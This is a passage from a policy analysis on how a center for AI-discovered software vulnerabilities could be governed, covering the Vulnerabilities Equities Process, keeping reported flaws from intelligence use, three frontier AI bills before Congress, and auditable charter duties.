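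The House members also asked whether Congress should consider federal accreditation of defenders. A hospital, for example, could apply once and show its accreditation to every developer. Because the government would decide whom to accredit, a hospital could challenge a refusal in court much more easily than it could challenge a developer's choice that officials had influenced.

### Keeping reported flaws away from the spies

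A center that collects software flaws also has to account for what the government does with them. Federal agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying or police work. The White House published the process's current charter in November 2017.

The charter sets up a review board with members from the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce departments, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA runs the board's secretariat. Members consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage an attack could do. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value to intelligence, the police and the military, and against the effects on American companies and relations with other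 countries. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. At least once a year, it reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret.

Since 2019, a law has required the government to give the congressional intelligence committees yearly figures on its handling of software flaws. Some of these figures are public. Those for 2023 show that the government disclosed 39 flaws, including 10 it had kept secret after an earlier review. They don't include the number of flaws it was still keeping secret, which software makers would most want to know.

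Critics also object that the process rests on executive policy, so a president can change it. The NSA runs the secretariat and has a strong interest in keeping flaws secret. Agencies can avoid a review if a contract limits what they may disclose. In 2016, the FBI paid an outside party to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone but did not buy the technical details, so it had nothing to submit. Still, publishing the process's members and criteria has not revealed any particular flaw. The administration could describe how it selects trusted partners in similar detail.

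The House members asked Cairncross whether the process needed adapting for an influx of flaws found by AI. The best change would be to keep flaws that companies report to a center out of the process. A power company that reports a flaw in a compression library wants a patch, and it won't report the next one if it suspects that the government might keep the first for its own use. CISA set a precedent in 2020, when it told civilian agencies to let outside researchers report flaws in the agencies' own systems and forbade the agencies to submit those reports to the process.

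Another reason is that the process discloses dozens of flaws a year, while Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in about two months. Even a short review of each would delay patches. Keeping a flaw secret is also less useful once AI models can find it, because another country's model may soon find it too.

The strongest objection is that a company might report a flaw that the NSA already uses, for example to watch a foreign military, and the operation would end once the maker released a patch. That would be a loss, but a flaw that a company has found was unlikely to stay secret for much longer. The NSA could still use the existing process for flaws that its own staff discover.

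A ban would need to cover more than formal submissions. Otherwise, the NSA could ask the center to work slowly on a certain report, or exploit the flaw while the volunteers wrote their patch. The center should refuse any delay requested for intelligence purposes, and no agency should be allowed to use what it reads there to attack other systems. The center might still sensibly delay disclosure for defensive reasons, such as keeping quiet about a weak encryption algorithm while companies replace it.

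### What the three bills would add

Three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
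|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (discussion draft) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
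| What it adds to accountability | Written findings for emergency orders, in the July version | A legal basis for the approvals that officials now give informally | Developers' liability when a model's unintended actions affect others |

A regulator created by law would be harder to abolish than one created by executive order, and Congress could give it duties and a budget of its own. But the bills mostly make developers answer to the government. None appears to give a defender who is refused access a right to an explanation or an appeal.

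Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Trahan has since revised, the commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Had this rule applied in June, Anthropic would have had a written finding to contest, although the bill also allowed a provisional order based on a preliminary determination.

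The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal approvals into an open licensing system. Developers would know that they needed permission and who could give it, which is an improvement even for people who dislike licensing. The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three on safety and the only one with a Republican backer. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028.

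A smaller bill from July 2026, the bipartisan Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, comes closer to the AI-ISAC. It would let AI developers and other groups share information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses. According to the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), it includes protections against anti-competitive behavior and lets the attorney general seek court orders against non-federal participants. Without this outside check, a member-run center's own members might be the only people able to discipline it.

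### Duties to write into a charter

Congress could require any of the three kinds of center to publish results as a condition of its legal protections or funding. In its August call for collective action, OpenAI suggested measuring cyber defense by how many organizations it protects, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work. A charter could turn aims like these into duties an auditor can check, but most of the obvious figures are easy to manipulate.

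| Duty | What the center would publish | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Get flaws fixed quickly | Median days from report to patch, and the share of flaws still open after 90 days | Staff could work on the easy flaws first |
| Serve small operators | Their share of access and of engineers' time, and how many of their flaws were fixed | A utility may have access and never use it |
| Explain refusals | Number of refusals by reason and type of applicant, and the share reversed on appeal | Staff could persuade weak applicants to withdraw |
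| Prevent leaks | Number of leaks and intrusions, and days until the people affected were told | A center that doesn't look will find none |
| Protect reports from misuse | Number of requests from intelligence agencies to delay a patch, and the center's answers | Officials could ask by telephone |
| Accept an outside audit | The auditor's public report, and the center's reply to each recommendation | The center could choose a friendly auditor |

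The median time to patch can mislead if it counts only the flaws that were patched. Suppose the center receives 100 flaws, software makers patch 60 of them in ten days each, and nobody ever patches the other 40. The median would be ten days, so the center should also report the share of flaws still open after 90 days, which would be 40%. Neither figure measures installation, so the center should also check a sample of hospitals and utilities to see whether they installed the patches.

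A center that decides which companies get a head start needs an auditor it can't hire or fire. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports a different arrangement for AI developers. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and will pay the auditors who examine them. For a center run as a federal program, GAO could be the auditor. For a shared clearinghouse, Congress could order a joint review by the inspectors general, and for a nonprofit, it could make a GAO audit a condition of federal money. The July FRONTIER bill would also have had GAO report every year on whether the organizations that test AI models were independent of the industry, and a center's auditors would need similar scrutiny.

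If the center fails in a duty, the people in charge should face consequences, but hospitals should not lose its help. If it published its figures late, Congress could withhold money from its head office while still paying the engineers who visit utilities. If it failed two audits in a row, its director could automatically lose the job. An expiry date for the whole center would be a harsher penalty, but the repeated lapses of the 2015 sharing law are a good argument against it, because Congress may miss the renewal deadline even when the center has done nothing wrong.
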